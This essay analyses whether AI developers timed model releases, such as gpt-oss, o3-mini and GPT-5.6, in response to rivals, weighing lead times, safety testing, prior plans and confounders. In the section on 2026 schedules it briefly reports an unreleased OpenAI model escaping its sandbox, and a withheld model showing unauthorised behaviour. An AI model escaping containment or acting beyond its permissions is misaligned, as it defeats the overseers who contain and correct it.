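The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for testers of GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper linked the change to competitive pressure, while OpenAI attributed it to more efficient evaluation, including automated tests.

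Whether OpenAI had time to train gpt-oss in response to R1 depends more on the length of safety testing than on the length of training. If pretraining took 17.5 days on 5,000 chips and post-training took nine days, as it did for Olmo 3, then a week of testing afterwards brings the total to about 34 days. Six months of testing brings it to about 209 days, which is longer than the 197 days between the releases of R1 and gpt-oss. Even with 10,000 chips, the total would be about 200 days. So if OpenAI tested gpt-oss for as long as GPT-4, and started only after training ended, R1 could not have caused the training run. Six months of testing after training isn't a credible minimum for 2025, because the Financial Times reported cuts to testing time and much of the testing can overlap with training. But the reported cuts concerned closed models, and OpenAI had good reason to spend longer testing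 a model whose weights it could never recall.

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was lengthening its development schedule. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. A second pause, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models, ran from 20 September to 1 October.

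On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Such safety work can lengthen training as well as the period between training and release.

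OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its stronger evidence requirements slow releases. Before a public release, staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use, so internal use has become a separate stage. Outside parties also test the most capable models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin independent assessments inside the company.

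The evidence that testing now takes longer consists mostly of new requirements and a few dated pauses. It includes no measured review times to compare with the Financial Times' figures. It also concerns OpenAI's most capable closed models, and testing a smaller open-weight model might take less time. Still, an analyst who applied early-2025 testing times to a late-2026 release would probably make *L* too short and accept some responses that were not feasible.

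Safety reviews can also move a release date for reasons unrelated to any rival. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure. An outside observer could mistake such a delay for a company holding back its model because a competitor had released a better one.

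Governments can also affect release timing. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the US administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer. A staggered release has no single date to count back from. Open-weight releases are simpler to date because everyone can download the weights from the same day.

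### Slow and fast decisions in July 2026

Three developers made announcements within about two weeks in July 2026:

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Thinking Machines publishes Inkling | – |
| 17 July | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 and promises its weights by 27 July | 2 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the prices of two GPT-5.6 models | 13 |

Moonshot can't have built K3 in answer to Inkling, because it would have had only two days. Pretraining computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens multiplied by the number of weights used for each token. Olmo 3 used 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took just under 1 million H100-hours. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which required about 10.5 times the computation. By this rough estimate, pretraining Inkling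 in two days at Olmo 3's efficiency would take more than 200,000 H100s. Newer chips would reduce that number, but post-training and testing would also have to fit into the two days. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total, almost three times as many as Inkling.

Inkling could still have affected the day Moonshot unveiled K3, since a company can move an announcement by a day or two. But the World AI Conference in Shanghai could also explain the date. A photograph accompanying Krywko's article shows Moonshot promoting K3 there that month, and a large conference is a good reason to announce a model whatever other companies are doing. Thinking Machines could conceivably have hurried Inkling out to get ahead of K3, but supporting this claim of an anticipatory release would take evidence that the company expected K3 that week.

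OpenAI's price cuts are different because a company can change a price in days. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI 不靠最贵的模型卖钱了*, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. It left the price of its most capable model, Sol, unchanged and added a faster mode at twice the price. The cuts came thirteen days after K3 and fifteen days after Inkling, which was ample time to decide on them after seeing either release.

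OpenAI attributed the price cuts to efficiency gains rather than competition. It said that Sol, working under human engineers, had rewritten low-level production software and designed hundreds of experiments, which reduced running costs by 20% and made token generation 15% more efficient. If these savings don't overlap, the cost of a token would fall by about 30% (0.8 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70). That would cover Terra's price cut but well under half of Luna's. OpenAI must have made other savings on Luna, accepted a lower margin, or expected a much lower price to bring in more customers. TMTPost favours the last explanation and describes Luna as the product OpenAI wants developers to use by default.

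The engineering and the price cuts could easily have had different causes. OpenAI probably began the efficiency work before 15 July, given the number of experiments involved, but it could have settled the size and date of the cuts in the last week of July. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July at half the price of its flagship, Fable 5. Inkling, K3 and Opus 5 all came early enough to have influenced the cuts, but OpenAI might have made the same cuts that week without any of them.

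## Checking for plans that predate the rival's release

A lead time can show that a developer had time to start a project after seeing a rival's model, but not that it started then. To establish that, an investigator needs to know what the developer already planned before the rival's release. Evidence of these plans can appear in launch-event recordings, executives' posts, calls for outside testers and press reports about unfinished projects.

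A *prior plan* is a commitment or intention to release that an investigator can date to before the rival's release. The date should come from a record made at the time. A company that announces an open model in August and says work began the previous autumn may be telling the truth, but it would have a reason to say so even if it weren't, because few companies like to look like imitators.

### Four grades of plan

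Some plans commit a developer to very little. The table sorts them by how much they leave for a rival's release to change.

| Grade | Typical evidence | What it rules out | What the rival could still have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General interest | An executive says that an open release would be a good idea | The rival gave the company the idea | Almost everything, including whether to publish |
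| Work reported under way | A news report that staff are preparing a model | The rival started that project | Whether the company finished and published it |
| Named model | The company shows a model and promises to release it | The rival prompted the choice of model | The date, the licence and the price |
| Public date, later kept | The company promises a day or a month and meets it | The rival moved the planned date by more than the promise's margin | The terms and the announcement |

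A plan is evidence only about the decisions it covers. For example, announcing a date for selling access to a model does not imply a plan to publish its weights. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights when it unveiled the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a week later, so that release can't have prompted Moonshot to open K3.

Failing to find a plan is much weaker evidence, as it is with internal memos, because companies keep most of their plans secret.

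### A date set before R1

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, eleven days after R1. OpenAI kept the weights private, but the release is still a useful test of timing because the rival is the same and the dates are unusually well documented. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) presented the launch as a follow-up to R1 but mentioned that OpenAI had previewed the model a month earlier.

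| Date | Event | Days from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Altman says OpenAI plans to launch o3-mini "around the end of January" | −31 |
| 10 January 2025 | OpenAI closes applications from outside safety testers | −10 |
| 17 January | Altman posts that the version is final and should ship in about "a couple of weeks" | −3 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek publishes R1 | 0 |
| 23 January | Altman says free users will get o3-mini | 3 |
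| 26 January | Altman promises Plus subscribers 100 queries a day | 6 |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini and gives Plus subscribers 150 messages a day | 11 |

Willison (2024) wrote down Altman's December promise in *Live blog* during the broadcast, and Windows Central reproduces the 17 January post in full. Two weeks after that post was 31 January. A Bloomberg story, which Gulf News ran under the headline *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*, nevertheless called the timing "expected" for this reason.

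Wired reported that OpenAI brought the release date forward in response to R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. The public promises were too approximate to settle this, but they do limit how much the date could have changed. If "a couple of weeks" from 17 January could mean up to three weeks, the latest planned date would be 7 February, and R1 could have brought the launch forward by at most seven days.

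R1 could also have led OpenAI to meet a release date that it would otherwise have missed. In *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan surveyed managers at computer hardware, software and telecommunications companies in the early 2000s. Each of the 113 managers in the analysis described their business unit's most recent preannounced product. About 70% of these products came out late, by an average of 9.3 weeks. If OpenAI was only as punctual as these companies, it would have had about a 30% chance of meeting its January date without R1. Even if R1 made punctuality certain, meeting the date would favour the hypothesis that R1 mattered by a likelihood ratio of about 3.3.

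The post of 17 January removes most of that evidence, because by then OpenAI had a final version and had begun the release process. A final version does not guarantee an on-time launch, as the later delay to GPT-6.1 Astra showed, but someone who put the chance of one at 90% would get a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The eleven-day gap is therefore almost no evidence that R1 set the date.

The terms of the launch are a better place to look for a response. Some were fixed in advance. The 17 January post also promised a same-day launch in ChatGPT and the API, because users had asked for it. But Willison's record of the December event doesn't mention free access. Altman announced free access on 23 January, three days after R1 had given people a free reasoning model, in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's 'o3-mini' is free for all users*. BGR, which argued that o3-mini was on schedule, reports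 the promise of 100 daily queries on 26 January, and five days later the figure was 150. Between those two dates, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*.

Companies often settle usage limits in the last week before a launch, so the extra 50 messages are only weak evidence of a response to R1. A change in February is stronger evidence. OpenAI had shown users only a summary of its models' reasoning, partly to stop rivals from using the full text. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that o3-mini then began to display a more detailed version. R1 displayed its reasoning, and without R1, OpenAI would have had less reason to loosen a policy that protected it from competitors.

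### The open model reported in 2023

Sam Altman discussed an open release in an internal OpenAI email in October 2022. In May 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was preparing an open-source language model, but OpenAI released no such model until gpt-oss, more than two years later.

This is a plan of the second grade, meaning that work was reported to be under way. It rules out the claim that DeepSeek gave OpenAI the idea of publishing a language model's weights. If the report was right, OpenAI also did not need R1 to begin work on an open-weight model.

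The May 2023 report leaves the more important possibility open, because twenty months passed between it and R1 without a release. Suppose that if OpenAI was still pursuing the project, it had a 90% chance of releasing it within that time. Someone who gave even odds in May 2023 that OpenAI would persist should then, by 20 January 2025, have put the probability that it was still pursuing the project at about 9%. The 90% is a guess, and a company can pursue something slowly, but a plan clearly becomes weaker evidence the longer it goes unfulfilled.

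The training data for gpt-oss runs to June 2024, so it was also not the model OpenAI was reportedly preparing in 2023. At most, the company had an earlier project with the same purpose, so the 2023 report does not prove that gpt-oss itself was already planned.

A company that revives a lapsed plan may still be responding to a rival, and the plan may even make responding easier. A company that has already debated an open release, and perhaps solved some of the legal and safety problems, can act faster when a rival gives it a reason. But it could equally well revive the project because of a policy change or a new customer. The 2023 report would exist in either case, so it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

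### Which releases OpenAI "pulled up"

One remark by Altman seems enough on its own to show that OpenAI changed its plans in response to R1. On 28 January 2025, he praised R1 on X, called it invigorating to have a new competitor, and added, "we will pull up some releases." Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces the post. To pull up a release is to bring it forward, so Altman was announcing a change to existing plans in a message about DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) read the post that way.

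Altman didn't name the releases, and the candidates are hard to check. o3-mini came out three days later, but OpenAI can have brought it forward by only about a week. Altman had promised the full o3 model "shortly after" o3-mini, and OpenAI released it in April, which looks more like a delay. Deep research, a ChatGPT research agent built on o3, appeared within days of o3-mini. GPT-4.5 followed on 27 February, fifteen days after OpenAI had named it as the next model it would ship, according to Thompson. OpenAI may well have brought deep research or GPT-4.5 forward, but it had announced no date for either before R1, so outsiders can't measure any change.

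InfoQ (2025) reported in February that competitors such as DeepSeek had prompted OpenAI to accelerate its schedule. It also described Altman's new roadmap, centred on GPT-5, a single model that would combine reasoning with voice and search. GPT-5 came out in August. That could be earlier or later than OpenAI had intended in January, and only an internal schedule from before 20 January could show which.

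Altman's post is good evidence that he wanted people to think OpenAI would move faster because of R1, but weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its schedule. DeepSeek's success had just set off a sell-off in technology shares, and OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion, so promising faster releases would have been useful even if the schedule stayed the same. The post is even weaker evidence about the timing of gpt-oss, because Altman did not mention weights and OpenAI had no announced open-weight release to bring forward.

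### Announcing early to hold off a rival

Economists and marketing researchers have studied such promises for decades, mostly in computing. Announcing a product early informs investors and gives customers and partners time to prepare. It can also stop customers from leaving for a competitor. Wu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Kohli in which about a quarter of such announcements responded to a competitor's announcement or launch. They also describe how Boeing responded to Airbus's plan for a double-decker airliner by announcing a stretched 747, then withdrew that plan in favour of a faster aircraft, which it later put on hold.

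*Vaporware* is a product that a company announces untruthfully. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, models it as a signalling game, in which one side knows something that the other must infer from its behaviour. An established company knows whether it can bring a new version to market, but a possible entrant does not. Claiming to have the product may keep the entrant away, because a bluff can look the same as a true announcement. Haan shows that bluffing can be an equilibrium strategy, meaning that the company cannot gain by abandoning it while the others behave as expected.

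In Levy's model, a company that would be slow to release an upgrade makes false promises only if customers expect it to tell the truth, and each successful bluff weakens that expectation. Mukherjee, in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, adds that vigilant consumers and media outlets make vaporware more damaging to the company that announces it. A missed date presumably hurts a company as closely watched as OpenAI more than it hurts most others. That makes OpenAI's dated promises more believable, but it adds less credibility to a phrase like "some releases", because nobody can show that the company broke such a vague promise.

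One way to grade a promise is therefore to ask what the developer would lose by dropping it. A developer that had only remarked that an open model would be nice to have would lose nothing. In a study described by emlyon business school, researchers classified 78 product announcements as costly and 71 as costless, using clues such as mentions of development or advertising spending. OpenAI's plan for o3-mini would count as fairly costly by this standard. The company had publicly demonstrated a working model, and its *Early access for safety testing* had invited outside researchers to apply before R1 was publicly released.

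How far to trust an announced date also depends on why the company made the announcement. In Wu and colleagues' survey, products that companies had announced to pre-empt or answer a competitor tended to be later than others (p = 0.016). The researchers suggest that companies in a hurry announce ideas they have barely worked out, then have to improve the product to match the rival's, and lose interest once the threat has passed. Only 16% of the managers they contacted replied, and the products were not AI models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a similar delay is plausible when a developer promises an open model in the week a rival publishes one.

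A plan that predates a rival's release can still be a response to that rival. When OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that it planned to launch o3-mini at the end of January, Willison's live blog already listed competing reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team, Google and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released R1-Lite-Preview, a forerunner of R1, in November and promised that open models would follow. OpenAI therefore chose its date before R1's release but after it had reason to expect something like R1. The December announcement makes it very unlikely that R1's release on 20 January shifted o3-mini's launch by more than a few days. OpenAI could still have picked the date with DeepSeek's next model in mind, or because o3-mini needed another month of safety testing. Events after R1's release can't distinguish these explanations, but evidence that OpenAI was discussing DeepSeek's plans before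 20 December would help.

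## Separating a rival's release from other causes at work in the same months

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. If OpenAI decided after that date to publish weights, its decision followed both events, and timing alone can't separate their effects. That winter, models were also getting cheaper, business customers wanted to run them on their own machines, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company for abandoning its original mission.

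### Confounders and mediators

If two releases have a common cause, that cause is a *confounder* for the question of whether one release led to the other. In the diagram below, falling costs could confound the link between R1 and gpt-oss. Each arrow means that one thing makes another more likely, and the question mark labels the claim being tested.

```
              Falling costs
             /             \
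            v               v
     DeepSeek's R1 --?--> OpenAI's gpt-oss
```

Testing the arrow with the question mark means imagining that costs fell exactly as they did but that R1 never appeared.

A *mediator* lies on the path between cause and effect. Suppose R1 alarmed officials in Washington, and their new enthusiasm for open models persuaded OpenAI to release gpt-oss. Policy would be a mediator, and gpt-oss would still be a response to R1, because without R1 the policy would not have changed. An analyst who attributes gpt-oss to the policy alone has mistaken part of R1's effect for a rival explanation.

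The change of president was a coincidence. Americans elected Trump in November 2024, and DeepSeek would probably have published R1 whoever had won. In a study of hundreds of releases, such a coincidence would hardly matter, because unrelated events would fall near some rival releases and not others. With a single release, there are no other cases to average over, so an unrelated event close to it distorts the inference as much as a true confounder would.

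### Date, model and developers

Three checks help to show how much a competing cause can explain.

- **Does it predict the right date?** The cause has to come before the decision, and it should also explain why the developer didn't decide a year earlier. Slow trends usually fail the second half of this check.
- **Does it predict the right kind of model?** gpt-oss is a reasoning model in two sizes, both small enough for modest hardware, under a licence with few conditions. Some causes would have led OpenAI to publish a model like this, while others would have been satisfied by almost anything.
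- **Does it predict the right set of developers?** A cause that affects the whole industry should change the behaviour of other companies, while one peculiar to OpenAI should not.

A cause that fails one check may still have influenced another part of the decision, and a slow trend can make a company ready to act when something else prompts it. Passing all three checks is only modest evidence that a cause mattered, since several causes can pass at once.

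The table lists the main candidates in OpenAI's case.

| Date | Event | Days from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI | −326 |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI proposes a new corporate structure | −24 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1, and the US administration changes | 0 |
| 10 February 2025 | A group led by Musk bids $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI | 21 |
| 12 March 2025 | Google publishes Gemma 3 | 51 |
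| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI announces an open-weight model and $40 billion of funding | 70 |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta publishes Llama 4 | 75 |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | 184 |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | 197 |

### A new administration

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and three days later he ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan. Under the finished plan, the government was to encourage open-source and open-weight models.

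The change of administration removed no real obstacle to publishing weights, although its timing fits. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests but did not forbid publishing weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. OpenAI could have published weights under Biden, so the new administration mainly changed how much political credit a company would get for doing so.

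The Action Plan came out 114 days after OpenAI announced its open model, too late to have prompted the announcement. OpenAI may have anticipated the plan, since the White House asked for comments in February and OpenAI sent its proposals on 13 March. The plan was published shortly before gpt-oss was released, so it could have affected the launch date but not the decision to publish.

Policy explains OpenAI's language better than its choice of model, because nothing in the policy called for a reasoning model or for one that fits on a laptop. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a post that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote on the day of the announcement. Lehane argued that American democratic AI needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party. A company would write this whether it was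 courting the new administration or worried about DeepSeek.

Not all other American developers became more open. Anthropic published no weights in 2025. Meta had been the leading American publisher of open models, but on 30 July, a week after the Action Plan, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

R1 may also have influenced the Action Plan's support for open models. A week after R1's release, Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. If R1 contributed to that support, then anything OpenAI did because of the support was indirectly a response to R1. The election can't be a mediator, because it came before R1's release.

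### Falling costs

AI has become much cheaper to use, but estimates of the rate differ. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used data from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated a fall of between fivefold and tenfold a year.

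In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a far slower price decline of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. The studies differ partly because Roodman and Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest models that reached a given score, whereas Zhu estimated how list prices changed across the whole market at constant quality. Zhu also measured the price per token, and the data did not establish that the price of a completed task fell, because newer models may use more tokens to finish the same job.

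The computation needed to train a model of a given capability has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is also about tenfold, though the paper describes its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counts only models that reached an existing level of capability with less computation than any earlier model, which is closer to what DeepSeek did. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only twofold to sixfold. Estimates vary this much because developers often keep their training computation secret and because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark.

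Even the fastest of these rates doesn't single out January 2025. At tenfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 3.5 in the 197 days between R1 and gpt-oss, and by the same factor in the 197 days before R1, when OpenAI published nothing. A gradual decline can cross a threshold that matters to a company, but anyone who proposes this has to say what the threshold was.

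OpenAI could have afforded to train an open model well before 2025, so the cost of training probably does not explain the timing of its gpt-oss release. The larger gpt-oss model took a reported 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. VentureBeat quotes the AI scholar Kai-Fu Lee's estimate that OpenAI was spending $7 billion to $8 billion a year. The run would have taken less than a thousandth of that budget, or less than a hundredth if it had cost ten times as much. Cheaper training does help to explain how a smaller company like DeepSeek could build R1.

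Falling prices could have mattered more by reducing the revenue OpenAI gave up when it gave a model away. If the price of a given capability falls fivefold to tenfold a year, a model that a company could sell in January will fetch only about 30% to 40% as much by August. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks similarly told Goldman that value was moving from the models to the applications and systems built around them. This explanation fits OpenAI's release of a model that was good but weaker than its best paid one. It also applies to Anthropic, though, which gave no models away.

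R1 may also have contributed to the fall in prices. Zhu found that prices fall in steps when new models enter the market, while the prices of existing models barely move. February and September 2025 account for half of the change in his index, and the models that entered in February included R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among closed models with middling science scores, but not among open models, and they suspect competition. So if OpenAI published because its smaller models were losing commercial value, R1 may have contributed to that loss. Zhu's index doesn't show how much of February's fall to attribute to each model.

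### Customers who wanted their own copy

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the planned release to customer demand in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, adjust how quickly the models responded, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Analysts outside OpenAI described the same demand. A bank may not want customer data to leave its own systems, as Rao told Goldman, and a manufacturer may want a model inside factory equipment that has no internet connection.

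This explanation best predicts the kind of model OpenAI released. Customers can run both gpt-oss models on their own hardware, fine-tune them, and adjust how long the models reason before answering. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed out that an open model would also let OpenAI serve a customer both in the cloud and on the customer's own devices without relying on another company's model. Google already had such an arrangement, with its closed Gemini models and smaller, open Gemma models.

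The date is harder to explain. Banks had confidential data in 2023 too, and VentureBeat reports that Llama had passed a billion downloads by March 2025, two years after its debut. Demand on that scale must have been visible to OpenAI long before R1. Lightcap described demand as growing while models improved, which allows for a tipping point in early 2025 but gives no reason to expect one. R1 may have increased demand by giving companies a free reasoning model they could run privately. Records of what OpenAI's customers were asking for in December 2024 would help separate the demand that already existed from any demand that R1 added.

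If customer demand were enough to cause a release, other companies that sell to businesses would also have published weights. Anthropic had many business customers and did not publish weights, so demand was not enough by itself, at least for a company with Anthropic's views on the risks.

### Musk's lawsuit and the restructuring

Musk's first complaint accused OpenAI of breaking a founding agreement to develop AI openly for the benefit of humanity. He withdrew it in June 2024 and filed a new case in federal court that August. Releasing an open-weight model would have given OpenAI something to cite in its defense.

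OpenAI also had reasons outside the courtroom to appear generous. It had begun as a non-profit, and it needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Opponents said the plan would betray the charity. SoftBank, the main investor in the $40 billion funding round, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced the funding and the open model on the same day.

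Unlike policy or costs, these pressures were specific to OpenAI, which is consistent with Anthropic not following. They also fit the date of the announcement reasonably well, since the restructuring plan came out in December 2024 and Musk made his bid in February. But the lawsuit began almost eleven months before R1 and led to no open model in that time. Corporate pressure also does little to explain the model's design. A company trying to satisfy a judge or an attorney general could have published an old model, such as GPT-3, with almost no effort and little risk to its sales. OpenAI instead trained new reasoning models that developers would want to use.

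### Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Meta, another open competitor, had been publishing Llama since 2023, and Rao called the company the standard-bearer for open-source AI in the West. When Altman announced the open model, he promised not to do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, a condition in Llama's licence. The joke was plainly about Meta, so rivalry with Llama is a good explanation for how OpenAI announced the licence. It may also explain the licence itself, although R1 had no such limit either.

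Competition from Llama is a poorer explanation for the change of policy. Llama had been available for two years without OpenAI publishing anything comparable, and Llama 4 came out five days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI knew that Llama 4 was coming and may have wanted to announce first. That would explain why the announcement came in the last week of March, but not why Altman's tone changed in January.

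Gemma 3 also came out after that change of tone, though before the formal announcement. Its largest version has 27 billion weights and runs on a single chip, which made it an obvious competitor to the smaller gpt-oss model. But neither Gemma 3 nor Llama 4 was a reasoning model at launch.

The influence of Alibaba's Qwen team is harder to separate from DeepSeek's. Qwen published QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model, in November 2024, two months before R1, and followed it with a stronger version in March 2025. We would therefore expect OpenAI to release the same kind of model whether it was responding to QwQ or to R1. But QwQ did not have R1's effect on the public and the stock market. Qwen might eventually have been enough to prompt a response if OpenAI was reacting to the existence of good open reasoning models, but only R1 could explain a reaction to the attention.

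Rao took something like the first view. He didn't see OpenAI's plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek and said that people in the field already knew Chinese start-ups had caught up. That may be true of specialists, but R1 could still have made the matter urgent for executives and investors.

### Why Anthropic and Google settle so little

A second developer exposed to the same events is a useful comparison because its behaviour helps show what those events tend to cause. Anthropic faced the same government, falling costs and demanding customers as OpenAI, and it kept its weights private. This counts against any claim that those causes were sufficient on their own. However, Anthropic was also exposed to R1, so the comparison weakens the case that R1 prompted OpenAI's release about as much as it weakens the case for the other explanations.

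Google had published Gemma models since February 2024, so R1 could have affected only which weights the company published and when. Gemma 2 came about four months after the first generation, and Gemma 3 came more than eight months after Gemma 2, so there is no sign that R1 sped up Gemma 3's release.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, makes a better comparison because American policy and Musk's lawsuit did not concern it. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models. On 14 February 2025, 25 days after R1, Baidu announced that it would open-source its next Ernie models from 30 June, and it did. R1 explains this reversal much better than American policy does. This is some evidence that R1 could lead a closed developer to open its models, though Baidu competed directly with DeepSeek in its home market and was probably under more pressure than OpenAI.

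Even if OpenAI changed its policy while Anthropic and Google did not, the contrast would be weak evidence. If exactly one of three similar companies changed its policy for some private reason, it would be OpenAI one time in three. Reducing that chance to the conventional one in twenty would take twenty comparable developers, more than there are at the frontier. These three are not very comparable either. Anthropic has its own views about the dangers of open weights, and Google earns most of its money from advertising. The companies also watch each other, so Anthropic's or Google's behaviour may be partly a reaction to OpenAI.

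### Releases before Lunar New Year

Holidays and conferences can bring releases together even when no developer is responding to another. *These are China's new AI models that have just been released* (Desmarais, 2026) describes such a cluster in February 2026. Zhipu published GLM-5 on 11 February, ByteDance upgraded its Doubao chatbot and its video generator over the following weekend, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 hours before the Lunar New Year holiday.

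None of these companies could have built a model in response to another's within a few days. At least one release plan was also public beforehand. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* cites a South China Morning Post report that Zhipu and MiniMax intended to release new models within two weeks. MiniMax was reportedly preparing M2.2 but released M2.5, so its plan changed, though perhaps only in the model's name.

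Rumours that DeepSeek would publish its V4 model before the holiday may have given the companies a second shared reason to release when they did. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) argues that the other developers hurried so that V4 would not make their models irrelevant. Both explanations predict releases in the same fortnight, so the date can't help choose between them. The other two checks are slightly more useful. A holiday deadline fits ByteDance's consumer products, since people have time to try a new app during it, while fear of V4 fits open-weight models aimed at developers, like GLM-5. The holiday should also affect only Chinese companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released models in the same period, which might mean that they feared V4 too, but major releases were so frequent by 2026 that a few American ones would probably have fallen in that fortnight anyway.

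Two of the companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, shared another cause, since both had recently listed their shares in Hong Kong and had new investors to impress. Zhipu released GLM-5 and raised its subscription prices, and within days its shares rose by more than 40% in a single day.

According to Recode China AI, Chinese companies usually spend the weeks before Lunar New Year resting and planning. If so, the calendar alone doesn't explain the cluster. DeepSeek published R1 nine days before the 2025 holiday, and *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) attributes the 2026 wave to a rhythm of releases that R1 started. The paper doesn't test this claim, but doing so would be easy. If the pattern began with R1, there should be few major releases before the holidays of 2023 and 2024 and many before those of 2026 and 2027. The holiday would then partly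 mediate R1's effect, because companies would be copying DeepSeek's choice of season.

Some companies may have rushed to beat DeepSeek's V4, but DeepSeek did not publish it before the holiday, so a list of that season's releases would not include it.

### GPT-5.6 and the US government

Government influence can also make release dates misleading. The US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, a family of three closed models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June 2026 and attributed the limits to this request. About 20 companies had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public release came 13 days after the preview, on 9 July.

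On 8 July, Musk said that SpaceXAI was making its Grok 4.5 model available to the public, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release*. OpenAI had already announced, late on Tuesday, that it would launch its models on Thursday, and it had finished them by June. Someone who knew only the two dates might mistake OpenAI's launch for an overnight response to Grok.

The government explanation passes all three checks. The public launch followed further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The request also fits the kind of model. In *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source told Axios that officials intervened over "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with Anthropic's model for cybersecurity professionals. Anthropic had trouble too, as the export-control order of 12 June had already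 led it to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

How long the request delayed GPT-5.6 is less certain. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, though not that the government would approve each customer, so the release might have taken some of the 13 days even without the request. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI needed permission and said that decisions on timing rest "entirely with the companies". That doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because a company can change its launch date to satisfy a request it was free to refuse.

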